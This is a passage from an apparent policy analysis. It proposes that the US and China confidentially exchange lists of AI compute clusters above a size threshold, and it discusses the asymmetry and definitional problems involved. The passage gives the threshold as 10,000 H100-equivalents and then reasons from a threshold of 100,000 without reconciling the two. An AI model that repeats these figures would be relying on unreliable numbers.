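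The dialogue could add a limited exchange of cluster data without creating the global structure that Washington opposes. Each government might send the other a confidential list of its sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, with their locations and approximate capacities. With a threshold of 100,000, the Chinese list might contain very few sites, and the Americans would probably feel they were giving much more than they received. Intelligence agencies would probably learn little from the lists. But the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as one cluster, and their September statements used different names even for the technology itself.
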